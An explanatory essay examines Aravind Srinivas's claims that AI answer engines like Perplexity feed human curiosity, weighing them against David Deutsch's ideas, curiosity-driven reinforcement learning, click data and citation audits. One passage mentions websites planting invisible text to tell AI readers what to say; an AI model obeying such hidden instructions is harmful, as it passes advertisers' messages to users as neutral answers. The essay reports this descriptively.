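# Aravind Srinivas on curiosity, knowledge and what AI does to human learning

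## What does Srinivas mean by curiosity and "where knowledge begins"?

Aravind Srinivas is the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company he co-founded in 2022. He grew up in Chennai, earned a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and held research posts at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI before starting the company. In interviews and talks he often says that curiosity is what makes humans special and that AI should serve it. By curiosity he means, roughly, the drive to choose questions and seek explanations without being told to. He thinks a tool that answers questions feeds this drive, because each answer gives a person something more to ask. His critics expect such tools to weaken curiosity, and say that people who get ready-made answers read fewer sources, do less research of their own and learn less.

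### How an answer engine works

Srinivas gave his fullest account of Perplexity on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024. In *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, he calls it an answer engine, meaning a service that searches the web and returns a written answer with citations instead of a list of links.

Suppose someone asks Perplexity what a deductible is. Perplexity first runs a fairly ordinary web search. It then pulls the paragraphs relevant to the question from the resulting pages, a step engineers call retrieval. It sends the question and those paragraphs to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned to write from a vast amount of text. Perplexity always instructs the LLM to write a concise answer from the paragraphs and to footnote every sentence. Below the answer, Perplexity lists related questions the user might want to ask next.

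The footnotes began with a problem at Perplexity, whose first employee wanted health insurance when the founders knew nothing about it. Srinivas says Google was little help because insurers bid so heavily for clicks on those searches. The founders connected a bot in their office chat to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, but it gave them wrong answers that they had no way of spotting. Srinivas and his co-founder Denis Yarats then remembered that every sentence in an academic paper needs a citation or an experimental result behind it, and that anything else is opinion, so they made the bot follow the same rule.

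A footnote shows where a sentence is supposed to have come from, but the cited page can be wrong, and the LLM can misread it. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2025) published, the student interviewer raised the question of whether Perplexity is ever wrong, and Srinivas answered, "More than you think."

The bigger worry for his view applies even when the answer is right. On the podcast Limitless, Srinivas said that people using a search engine had to type a few keywords, open the links, read them, and work out for themselves what it all meant. An answer engine does most of that for them. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for giving a tool mental work that a person would otherwise do. If people used to learn by doing that work, they could learn less from a good answer than they did from a mediocre list of links.

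### Why knowledge "begins" with an answer

Perplexity's search bar carried the slogan "where knowledge begins". Srinivas means that there is always more to ask after an answer, because knowledge has no end. When Fridman asked whether Perplexity was really a search engine, Srinivas said he thought of it as a "knowledge discovery engine", and that "the journey begins after you get an answer". The user may have to ask again after a poor answer, or may want to dig deeper after a good one.

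Fridman and Srinivas tried Perplexity during the recording. Fridman asked whether Perplexity is a search engine or an answer engine, then clicked on a suggested follow-up about whether it could replace Google. Srinivas pointed out that Fridman had not intended to ask that. Fridman later complained mildly that the suggestions stick too closely to the topic and said he would like some wild ones. Srinivas liked the idea and compared it to "epsilon-greedy", a rule where a learning program mostly takes the action that looks best but occasionally tries a random one.

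"There is no end to knowledge" seems true, but it supports Srinivas's argument less than he suggests. There are always more questions to ask, but a particular person may not ask them. Someone who wanted to know what a deductible is may close the tab once they have the answer. A podcaster who loves rabbit holes, sitting next to the company's chief executive, is an unusually favorable test case.

At Stanford in June 2025, Srinivas gave the slogan a moral side, calling the pursuit of wisdom "almost like a moral duty". He said people in his circles in Chennai respected the well-read more than the rich. In his view, wealth stops motivating a person past some threshold, whereas knowledge never runs out, so if he had to choose one measure of progress, it would be understanding the world better.

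In his TED AI talk of October 2024, *How AI Will Answer Questions We Haven't Thought to Ask*, Srinivas (2024) also argued that a Harvard professor and a poor student in a developing country will get the same answers. Who you are and whom you know will then matter less, he said, and "what matters is the next question you're going to ask". He conceded at Stanford that the premium services sit behind paywalls. But even with equal access, two people get the same answer only if they ask the same question, and the professor already knows a great deal about what is worth asking.

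### What he takes from David Deutsch

Srinivas says he got the "no end to knowledge" idea from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who also writes on the philosophy of science. He told Fridman that, according to Deutsch, new knowledge starts from a spark of curiosity to seek explanations.

Deutsch (2011) says in *The Beginning of Infinity* that being curious about something means believing that your existing ideas fail to capture or explain it. Your explanation conflicts with some standard that it fails to meet, and Deutsch calls any such conflict of ideas a "problem". For example, people wondered about the stars because they believed that lights need fuel and that unsupported things fall, yet the stars kept shining and stayed up. Solving a problem means creating an explanation that removes the conflict. Deutsch also quotes a passage that would suit Srinivas's search product, in which the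 philosopher Karl Popper describes the pleasure of solving one problem and finding many new ones behind it.

In the same chapter, Deutsch is much gloomier about what curiosity achieves alone. For thousands of generations, people wondered what stars are. He says this was exactly the right thing to wonder about, and they had the same eyes and brains as modern astronomers, but they found out nothing. Progress began only when a whole community took up a tradition of criticism and started looking for good explanations, by which he means ones that are hard to vary.

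Deutsch illustrates this with the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because a marriage contract obliges Persephone to return to the underworld each year, and her mother Demeter grieves. You could replace the contract with an escape, or Demeter with a Norse god, and the story would account for winter just as well, because nothing about winter depends on those details. In the true explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. If you change any part of that, it no longer explains the seasons. The tilt theory also implies that the southern hemisphere has its winter during the northern summer, which you could work out without ever leaving the Mediterranean. Deutsch calls this "reach", and it is one of the things he means by a beginning of infinity. A very long chain of questions and answers need not be a beginning of infinity, because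 every answer in it could be as easy to vary as the Persephone myth.

So Srinivas has borrowed the first half of the theory and says much less about the second, which is criticism. But he has described one critical habit that Deutsch would presumably approve of. On Limitless, he said that when he reads a book, he asks an AI to tell him, chapter by chapter, where the author could be wrong.

Deutsch and Srinivas are further apart on authority. Deutsch holds that no source of knowledge is authoritative. He thinks philosophers have wasted enormous effort by turning "how do we know?" into "by what authority do we claim?", which replaces the search for truth with a search for certainty or endorsement. At Stanford, Srinivas wanted every sentence of an answer to come from a web source with some "domain authority or trust score". He told Fridman that truth needs scientific backing and peer review,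 and that "a bunch of people have to agree on it". That is pretty close to what Deutsch means by endorsement. The best defence of the footnotes is that readers can use them to check the answer, which would make them tools of criticism, but only if readers follow them.

Deutsch's theory also poses a problem for the TED talk. If curiosity is a conflict between ideas, you need ideas before you can be curious. Deutsch notes that a magic trick that baffles an adult may bore a small child, who has not yet learned what is supposed to be impossible. An equal supply of answers would therefore not make people equally good at finding the next question, at least until they had absorbed the answers.

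### The claim that AI does not ask

Srinivas uses curiosity to distinguish people from machines. He told Fridman that even if AI learns to reason brilliantly, "it's us still asking them to go explore something". He could imagine an AI researching a hard question as thoroughly as the physicist Richard Feynman, but could not yet see how one would match Feynman's habit of being interested in so many things. On Limitless, he gave the example of Einstein, who even with every scientific tool in the world would still have had to wonder what happens to Newton's mechanics at the speed of light.

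He has not softened this view since. In an interview with the podcaster Prakhar Gupta, reported in Storyboard18's *AI can solve problems but humans decide what matters, says Perplexity CEO* (2026), Srinivas said that AI is very good at solving, optimising and verifying, while people decide which problems are worth solving. He also said that no AI system had yet asked a foundational question purely out of curiosity.

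Srinivas's claim that "curiosity makes humans special" is too broad to test as it stands, and is most plausible as a claim about wanting explanations. Monkeys, rats and octopuses also explore things for no obvious reward. In Science Friday's *Probing Humanity's Endless 'Why?'* (2017), the astrophysicist Mario Livio says that other animals are curious but only humans worry about reasons and causes. In Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023), Deutsch similarly says that "explanatory creativity" sets people apart. He argues that many species would have benefited from making campfires, but none evolved to do it because the partial steps are useless on their own and evolution cannot plan ahead.

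Fridman asked whether an AI could follow the chain of questions by itself, since Perplexity already generates each next question. Srinivas replied that the user decides and the suggestions are only guidance. That is a fair answer, but the user's part can be quite small. In the demonstration, the software generated the follow-up question and Fridman clicked on it.

### Paying a machine to be surprised

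Researchers have tried to build curiosity into software. Srinivas mentioned work by the Berkeley professor Alexei Efros in which a program got through "a whole Mario game or a level" using curiosity alone. The paper is *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Pathak, Agrawal, Efros and colleagues.

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect reward. In a video game the reward is normally the score. Pathak and colleagues took the score away and paid the agent for its own prediction errors. At each moment $t$ the agent has a screen $s_t$ in front of it and takes an action $a_t$, such as a jump. One neural network boils the screen down to a short list of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$. A forward model then takes those numbers and the action and predicts the numbers for the next screen, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.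 The reward is the size of the miss:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a positive constant that scales the reward. When the agent has run past the same pipe a thousand times, the forward model predicts the next screen almost perfectly and the reward falls to almost zero. The model predicts poorly in unfamiliar places, so the reward there is higher, which pushes the agent further through the level.

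Without a score, the agent got through a little over 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It stalled around a pit that takes a long, exact series of key presses to clear. Srinivas's summary overstates the 2017 paper's result, but it fits a follow-up, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). In that study, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues ran many more copies of the game in parallel, and their agent reached 11 levels.

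In a well-known failure of this method, an agent rewarded for prediction error may watch television static forever, because static can't be predicted and the error never shrinks. Pathak and colleagues had a partial remedy. They also trained the network that produces $\phi$ to work out from two successive screens what action the agent had taken. This encourages the network to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect and drop the rest. The method still worked well when static covered 40% of the picture. But when Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent the remote control, the agent's actions did affect the noise, and learning slowed drastically.

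Deutsch's conjuring tricks illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. Someone who has watched the cups and balls fifty times can predict every step and still have no idea how the trick works. By then, an agent using the formula above would get no reward from the trick and would move on, just when a curious person might start to get annoyed and interested. Static would keep producing prediction errors, even though there is little in it to explain. Prediction error is a clever stand-in for curiosity, but it isn't the desire for an explanation. Srinivas made a related point when he said that the method works in games because designers build them to keep leading the player to new things. Judging by this research, at least, he was right that nobody had copied human curiosity.

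### The claim in 2026

Srinivas also told Fridman in 2024 that AI systems could not yet come up with a truly new idea, even at the level of an ordinary PhD student, although he saw nothing that made it impossible. His assessment of what AI could do is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, but the rest are more than enough to show that AI produces new knowledge.

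The claim about curiosity may fail too, depending on whether Srinivas means choosing experiments, choosing questions, or wanting to know. He tends not to distinguish between these.

People are no longer the only ones who choose experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Deciding what to try next, given a goal, is a large part of what scientists mean by good taste.

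But people had set the goals, and the same is true of the mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This fits what Srinivas says about choosing questions, but it is weaker support than it looks. Because the model was given the problems, its results are very little evidence of which ones it would have chosen itself, or whether mathematicians would have thought much of the choice.

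His own career also makes the line look less clear. He told the Stanford audience that when he arrived at Berkeley, he expected to knock on his adviser's door with a thesis idea. Instead, the lab had him help a senior student with the student's own idea, and he had to earn his way to an original one. If people slowly learn to pick good research questions by first working on other people's, it is hard to see why AI could not eventually learn to do so too.

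Wanting to know is different, and Deutsch again explains it better. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations and only secondarily about turning them into actions. He was speaking with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

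This test is surprisingly easy to fool, because an LLM can write a fluent account of why it chose a problem whether or not the account is true. Deutsch's earlier test, in the interview with Naval, was stricter. He would start to take a program seriously if someone set it to play chess and it replied that it preferred checkers, without anyone having told it about checkers. He admitted that even then it is hard to tell from outside whether a programmer had put the preference there.

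Of the two remaining parts of Srinivas's claim, the one about choosing questions could prove false quite soon, if a laboratory lets a model pick its own problems and mathematicians find them interesting. He could still say that the model did not care about the answers, and it is not obvious what experiment would prove him wrong.

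## Why does he think AI answers make people learn more?

In interviews over two years, Srinivas has given several reasons why easier answers would make people learn more. In June 2024 he told Fridman that people ask more when asking is easy, that an AI can explain things at the reader's level, and that people who can check claims will care more about the truth. At the University of Chicago in autumn 2025, he said that an AI assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions frees up time to explore. On Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026, he added that social feeds suppress curiosity, that AI revives it, and that schools should reward good questions over right answers.

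### What he learned about health insurance

His best example is the health insurance problem that led to Perplexity's footnotes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Srinivas said that he had not cared about insurance for himself and that his married co-founders had it through their spouses. When the first employee asked about it, he did not know who the providers were or what coinsurance and a deductible were.

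An answer engine is well suited to this kind of ignorance. A deductible is what the patient pays each year before the insurer starts paying, and coinsurance is the patient's share of the bills after that. If a plan has a $1,000 deductible and 20% coinsurance, an employee who needs a $6,000 operation pays the first $1,000 and a fifth of the remaining $5,000, or $2,000 in all. Someone who has just worked through this might wonder what happens if the operation costs $200,000, and would then learn that plans usually cap what the patient pays in a year, sooner than they would from a page of insurers' ads.

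A plain chatbot can explain deductibles too, but the founders' chatbot was making mistakes, and citations gave them a way to find those mistakes. Citations do not prevent every error, though. Srinivas told Fridman that the search may return irrelevant pages, or the right pages with outdated text, and that too much text can confuse the model. These problems matter much more for this year's premiums than for the meaning of "deductible", because one outdated page can produce a wrong price with a real citation. So Srinivas could learn the vocabulary faster, but he would still have had to check prices and terms with the insurers and work out what his employee needed.

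Advertisers that used to bid for the top link, such as insurers, now have a reason to try to get into the AI's answer. Srinivas told Fridman that a website can use invisible text to tell any AI that reads the page what to say, and he called the defence against this "a cat and mouse thing".

### Making it easier to ask

Srinivas thinks that everyone is curious but few people are good at putting their curiosity into a question. He told Fridman that this is a bigger enemy for Perplexity than Google is. His mother, whose English is not very good, once complained that Perplexity's answers were irrelevant. His first instinct was to blame her query, but he then decided that the product should have understood her anyway. His argument that AI answers make people learn more is pretty strong for people like her, who were already curious but had trouble phrasing a search.

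He also thinks people can now ask questions they could not ask before. An early Perplexity demo let users ask which Twitter accounts both Fridman and Elon Musk followed. Answering that previously would have taken a database query.

He then went further and said that "a better product should be one that allows you to be more lazy". He acknowledged that making people write clearer sentences forces them to think, and agreed that this was good, but he still preferred to let them be lazy because products need "some magic". This is odd for someone who thinks the next question is what matters. The software saves people a chore if they know what they want to ask and only struggle with the grammar, but if they don't yet know what they want to ask, working it out may be the useful part.

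Making it easier to ask questions does not guarantee that people will ask interesting ones, either. Srinivas says Perplexity's first release went viral because people typed in their own social media handles and shared the results, some of which were hilariously wrong. He knew that would not last, and was more encouraged that people kept using the product over Christmas 2022. In January 2023 the company added conversation and suggested questions. Usage started growing exponentially, and many people clicked on the suggestions. He says he "had nothing" in the way of a mission until then, when he and his co-founders came up with one about knowledge and curiosity.

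### Simple explanations and checkable ones

Srinivas often asks Perplexity for a very simple explanation. He did this with investing terms because he did not want to look ignorant in front of investors. When he reads a new AI paper, he asks for the equations instead. Perplexity's Pages feature also lets users publish articles and choose an audience of beginners or experts. A traditional search engine gives beginners and experts the same links.

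This seems like an advantage, and a good human tutor does something similar. But beginners need the simplification most and are the least able to notice what it leaves out. Srinivas complained to Fridman that the simple versions sometimes go too far and explain everything with a lemonade stand. He could tell when that happened, but a complete beginner might have been satisfied with the explanation.

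He made a similar slip when he imagined someone with no understanding of search who wants to start a search company. He said an hour of questions could be worth a month of talking to experts. One question on his list was "What is BM25?" BM25 is a standard formula for scoring how well a page matches a query, and a beginner would not know to ask about it.

In the most hopeful part of his argument, Srinivas wants people to become more truth-seeking "just because they have the tools to", and to check facts instead of relying on what others tell them. But Perplexity has also sold itself on sparing people the work of comparing answers, which is a large part of checking facts. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, quotes a January 2024 blog post in which Srinivas wrote that users had no need to "click on different links, compare answers, or endlessly dig for information".

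Perplexity's founders had a version of this debate when they designed the product. Some people wanted to keep the links in view so that users could read for themselves when an answer was wrong. Srinivas preferred to bet that the models would improve and errors would become rare. If he is right, people may well believe more true things, but they would do so by trusting a better source rather than by becoming truth-seekers.

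### "6 to 18 times more questions"

The most impressive figure supporting his view comes from Perplexity research, which found that people ask 6 to 18 times more questions when AI is inside their browser rather than in a separate window. *Fireside Chat with Perplexity AI's Aravind Srinivas Offers Look into the Future*, an account of his visit by the University of Chicago's Polsky Center, cites the research. The browser is Comet, which Perplexity launched in July 2025.

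The figure comes from the company's October 2025 announcement that Comet was free for everyone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the increase was in users' first day after downloading Comet, an important detail that Chicago's account leaves out. TechRepublic's *Perplexity Throws Open the Doors to Its Comet AI Browser* also gives it as a first-day figure and quotes the company's complaint that "the internet has stifled our curiosity".

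The first day with a new browser is far from typical, because people are trying it out. The number also covers the months when only subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, people from a waitlist and a few other groups could get Comet. And some of the extra questions people ask Perplexity may be ones they would have typed into Google before they moved from Chrome to Comet.

The company's own later research suggests that the early users were unusual, so Comet did not necessarily make them inquisitive. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people used Comet's built-in agent, which takes actions on websites for the user, between July 9 and October 22, 2025. Yang is at Harvard and the other five authors are at Perplexity. The average user from the July launch-day group made nine times as many requests to the agent as the average user who joined when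 Comet opened to everyone in October. The July group had up to fifteen weeks and the October group only three, which may account for part of the gap. But the July users were also twice as likely to use the agent at all. Use was heavier in richer and better-educated countries, and more than 70% of the agent's users worked in a handful of fields such as digital technology, academia and finance.

Even a lasting rise in questions would not necessarily mean that people learn more. With one search, Srinivas could have found a good article on health insurance that explained premiums, deductibles, coinsurance and which doctors a plan covers. With an answer engine, he might ask three questions, one about each of the first three topics, and learn less than he would have from the article because it never occurred to him to ask about doctors. Someone else, who would have given up on the article, might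 ask ten good questions and learn more.

Srinivas more or less admitted this in 2024. He and Fridman were discussing a future AI that could offer people new ideas, and Fridman suggested it would be cool to optimize for how many times it made the user think. "Truly think," Srinivas agreed, and added that this was hard to measure. When Fridman asked about frustrated users who leave without a word, Srinivas said a product like Perplexity should track how many queries delighted the user, because delighted users come back. That makes sense for a startup, but an explanation can delight people without making them think.

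### What Perplexity gains from curiosity

Perplexity does better when people ask more, so Srinivas has an obvious interest in believing that asking more is good for them. He told Fridman that he had always wanted a company where more use brings in more data, which improves the product and attracts more use. Sacra's analyst profile, *Perplexity's Query-Driven Data Flywheel*, similarly describes how individual queries help Perplexity learn what people mean, which answers satisfy them, and who is about to buy something.

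His defence is that the incentives on social media are much worse. He told Fridman that social apps need drama because it drives the engagement that advertisers want, whereas Perplexity should cater to "human curiosity, but not the human drama". This argument has some merit, because an extra question on a flat subscription uses computing power and brings Perplexity no extra fee, while an extra hour of scrolling on a social app means more ads. At Chicago he said the company was looking at subscriptions and at taking a share when its AI saves a user money.

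Still, Perplexity has sold ads too. According to Sacra, they were sponsored follow-up questions, which put advertising where readers are supposed to follow their curiosity. Someone who had just learned what a deductible is could have seen a next question that an insurer had paid for. Srinivas also told Fridman that he liked Instagram's ads because they hardly look like ads, which is a strange thing to admire if you want people to become more careful about what they believe.

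He also wanted to turn Perplexity's Discover tab, which showed a selection of news, into a personalized feed, "a timeline for your knowledge". A feed of explanations is probably better for people than a feed of arguments. But the company would still have to decide what to optimize it for, and clicks are much easier to measure than how much people think.

### Handing over the work

At Chicago, Srinivas said that routine tasks leave people less room to explore, and that once an assistant handles them, "people can focus on what interests them". By February 2026 Perplexity had a product called Computer for delegating whole tasks, and he told Fortune (2026) that he felt he had "a swarm of agents" working for him. His staff were using Computer to debug code, analyze metrics and produce marketing material.

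People can spend the time they save on anything, including more work. Yang and colleagues classified what a random sample of 100,000 users asked Comet's agent to do, but did not measure how users spent the time they saved. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing email made up 36% of the requests. Learning and research came second with 21%, ahead of media with 16% and shopping with 10%. Over time, requests shifted away from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers.

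Srinivas could take some comfort from this, since people evidently do bring their agents tasks related to learning. Courses alone accounted for 13% of requests, and help with exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. But he argued that the assistant would do the chores and leave the exploring to the person. Yang and colleagues define these requests as ones where the agent carries out a task for the user, and they studied use, so their data cannot show whether anyone learned from the help. Some students may have wanted a hint, but others were probably handing over work that was meant to teach them something.

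In September 2025 Srinivas announced that students could have Comet for free. A few weeks later a user posted a 16-second clip on X of Comet racing through a Coursera assignment after being told to "Complete the assignment", and proudly tagged Srinivas. He replied, "Absolutely don't do this." Roytburg (2025), in *Perplexity's 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*, describes the user as a developer, although the headline calls him a student. NDTV's *Comet AI Finishes Ethics Course, Perplexity CEO Says "Don't Do This"* names him as Amrit Nigam, a web developer, and says the course was "AI Ethics, Responsibility and Creativity", whereas Roytburg says it was web design.

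His reply is less convincing because Perplexity had been advertising the same thing. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) reproduces screenshots of the company's ads shared by Guy Curtis, who studies academic integrity at the University of Western Australia. In one ad, a student mixes a drink and boasts that Comet wrote a whole assignment in the meantime. Another reads, "Let Comet ace your way through school." The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat* reports that Perplexity also paid people $20 for each US student they got to download Comet.

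When The Verge asked about cheating, Perplexity's spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, answered that people have cheated with every learning tool since the abacus, and that "cheaters in school ultimately only cheat themselves". This may be true, but it concedes the critics' point that a student can get a right answer from the product and learn nothing.

Educators were angry, though they disagreed about what to do. In *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*, Watkins wrote that Srinivas did not seem to know what his own marketing team was selling, and urged universities not to buy Comet. He also said that he and many professors had enjoyed using Perplexity. The Network for Public Education carried a post that supported Watkins's call for a boycott but said it was unlikely to work, since another company would take Perplexity's place. The post also mentions Anna Mills's plea for AI companies to build technical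 barriers against agents doing coursework, and concludes that the companies have no incentive to do so.

Norman (2025) preferred redesigning assessments to measure what students have really learned over banning AI. He also explained that Comet makes the problem harder because once a student logs in to a course website, the browser's assistant can see the page too, so a login no longer keeps the AI out.

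Srinivas's own proposal, that schools reward good questions over right answers, is close to Norman's position. Under it, a tool that produces right answers would do less damage. But Perplexity suggests questions too, so a student could hand those in just as easily. A teacher would probably have to ask the student in person why the question was worth asking.

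## Do people who get AI answers still read the sources?

When Srinivas told Fridman about looking for health insurance, he complained that Google wants people to "click on all these links and read for yourself". He sees this as a chore that suits Google and its advertisers. His critics think reading and comparing several pages is a large part of how people learn about a subject and judge whom to believe. A cited answer could satisfy both sides if people also opened its sources, but the evidence suggests that they rarely do.

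### The debate over showing links

Early on, people at Perplexity debated whether to keep the links in view in a side panel next to the answer. One argument for the panel was that answers could be wrong. Another, Srinivas said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, was that people sometimes want to explore, and then an answer is the wrong thing to give them. He responded that they could still go to Google, which is odd because Perplexity is a product for curious people.

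Srinivas bet that errors would become rare as models improved and Perplexity's index of web pages got fresher. He said that hallucinations (things the AI makes up) would "drop exponentially". He expected many rare kinds to remain, but thought people would find it harder and harder to think of a question that triggered one. He made the bet partly for commercial reasons. He thought a startup could only have an impact on search by doing something Google did not want to do, and answering every query would cost Google a lot of money.

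Perplexity still footnotes its answers, so anyone who wants to read the sources can. But if Srinivas wins the bet, people will have less and less reason to read them, and will be more likely to miss the remaining errors.

### What a single answer can hide

The best-known critique, Shah and Bender's *Situating Search* (2022), slightly predates Perplexity. They were responding to proposals from Google for a language model that would answer questions like an expert. They imagine someone asking who can help them avoid eviction. A page of links would show government offices, religious and secular charities, and some predatory companies, so the person would learn that there are several kinds of help and that some are dangerous. A model could combine any of these pages into one answer, and the person would not see the range of options.

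Shah and Bender also think that an answer sounds final, while a list of links encourages people to keep looking. A search engine can also answer a bad question without challenging its premise. In 2021, Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which has around 40 million speakers.

Some of the critique is out of date. In the University of Washington's account of the paper, Bender recalls a friend who waited on hold for a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. A list of links, Bender says, would have made the different plans easy to spot. The paper claims that an AI would need "science-fiction level advances" to sort out this kind of confusion as a librarian would, but current chatbots can easily ask which plan someone has. The eviction example holds up better. A good answer engine could list the kinds of help, but the reader still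 couldn't see what it had left out.

There is some evidence that Perplexity's answers hide disagreement. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to several AI search products in August 2025. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. Perplexity's answers were one-sided on more than 83% of the questions, the worst result of the three standard search products compared, and were nearly always very confident. The questions were loaded, though, and the researchers didn't test what a page of ordinary links would have shown. Someone who types the fossil fuel question into Google may well get a page of articles supporting its premise.

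Shah and Bender accept that a direct answer suits simple lookups, such as the height of Mount Fuji. They worry more about searches where people are learning or investigating, and they value what people stumble on along the way. In their follow-up, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they defend some "friction", because the effort of searching gives people a chance to question what they find and rethink what they asked. They concede that showing sources next to a summary reduces the risk of misleading people, but they expect an appealing summary to discourage people from opening those sources. They also call for studies of how often people open them.

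Bergstrom and West, who also teach at the University of Washington, challenge Srinivas more directly in *Blue Links Matter*, citing his argument that AI has made blue links obsolete. They think the whole point of replacing search engines with LLMs is to save people "the trouble of thinking about sources at all". They give the example of a Google AI summary from December 2024 that named four US presidents as graduates of their university, three of whom had died before it existed.

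But they also describe a search that went as Srinivas would hope. They half remembered a mathematical idea from college, described it to ChatGPT, and learned that it was called the power mean. With the name, they easily found a detailed and trustworthy page about it. They are two professors who teach people to trace claims to their sources, though, so they may be more likely than most people to read on after getting an answer.

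### How often people click

The best data on ordinary users come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, and collected 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. It reran the searches in April and found that about 18% produced an AI summary.

When there was a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

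PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* quotes Google as saying the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The comparison is flawed because the two groups contained different kinds of searches. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types the name of a website usually wants to click on it, and would probably do so with or without a summary. So some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates may come from what people were searching for. This doesn't affect the 1% figure, which matters more for whether people check an AI's sources.

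The same data support Srinivas in another way. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, so most searches never involved reading a source. With a summary, they clicked on a result in 8% of visits and on a link in the summary in 1%. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they removed about six clicks per hundred searches, a much smaller loss than critics tend to imply. However, the summaries appeared most often on long questions, where reading a source was more likely to be worthwhile.

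Clicks are also a crude measure of reading. Someone who wanted the height of Mount Fuji and left without clicking probably got what they needed, but Pew can't tell them apart from someone who left believing a wrong answer. It also can't tell whether someone who clicked read the whole article or closed the page after three seconds.

Srinivas expects fewer visits to the sources. Kahn (2025), in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI*, quotes him saying that his company has been open with publishers that "this new interface will not send you as much traffic anymore". According to figures Kahn cites from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, Google now copies about 18 pages from publishers for every visitor it sends them, up from two in 2015, and OpenAI copies 1,500. These ratios understate how inclined readers are to click, because AI companies also copy pages to train their models.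 Kahn gives no figure for Perplexity, whose users may click more than Google's because they chose a product that advertises its citations.

Bergstrom and West worry that if nobody follows the links, people will have little reason to write good pages. Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publishing partnerships, similarly told Kahn that the company cannot succeed unless publishers do.

### Do the citations support the answers?

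Perplexity is good at providing citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026) covered 380 answers to mental health questions from each of three products. Only one Perplexity answer had no citation, compared with 27 from Google's AI summaries and 55 from ChatGPT.

An AI can attach a citation to a sentence that did not come from the cited page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model adds a citation is separable from whether the passage is the source of the statement. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant link between how often six models cited sources and how accurate they were, although six models is too few to rule one out.

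*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit that includes Perplexity. In March and April 2026, the researchers put 11,200 real questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten AI models with web search. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another LLM compare each page with the text that cited it. Its judgments matched those of human checkers about 90% of the time in a sample of 200 citations.

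For 34.1% of the citations from Sonar, Perplexity's standard model, a reader who opened the cited page could not verify the claim there. The failure rate was 18.0% for Sonar Reasoning Pro, which works through a problem before answering. Across all ten models, it ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini.

These numbers may be a bit unfair to Perplexity. The researchers used its models through the developer interface, so the consumer product may do better or worse. They also judged two sentences around each Perplexity footnote, and one of those sentences may have belonged to a different footnote.

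A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, which supported it. Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations didn't support the claims. In another case, Sonar answered a question about swimming in dirty water with claims that were not in the probiotics seller's blog it cited. About 30% of Sonar's citations were to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

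Other audits give quite different rates:

- Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 40–68% of citations were accurate across Perplexity, You.com and Bing's chatbot. Their automated judge agreed only moderately with humans. They also report that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, which is hard to square with their finding that 58% of that mode's citations were accurate.
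- *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked 12,175 cited statements in Google's AI summaries on medical questions, and the cited pages failed to support 52.9% of them.
- *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that judged only about 11% of 98,020 claims to be insufficiently supported.

The audits differ in their questions, products and strictness, so their results can't be read as a trend. But even the lowest figure is far too high to treat a footnote as proof.

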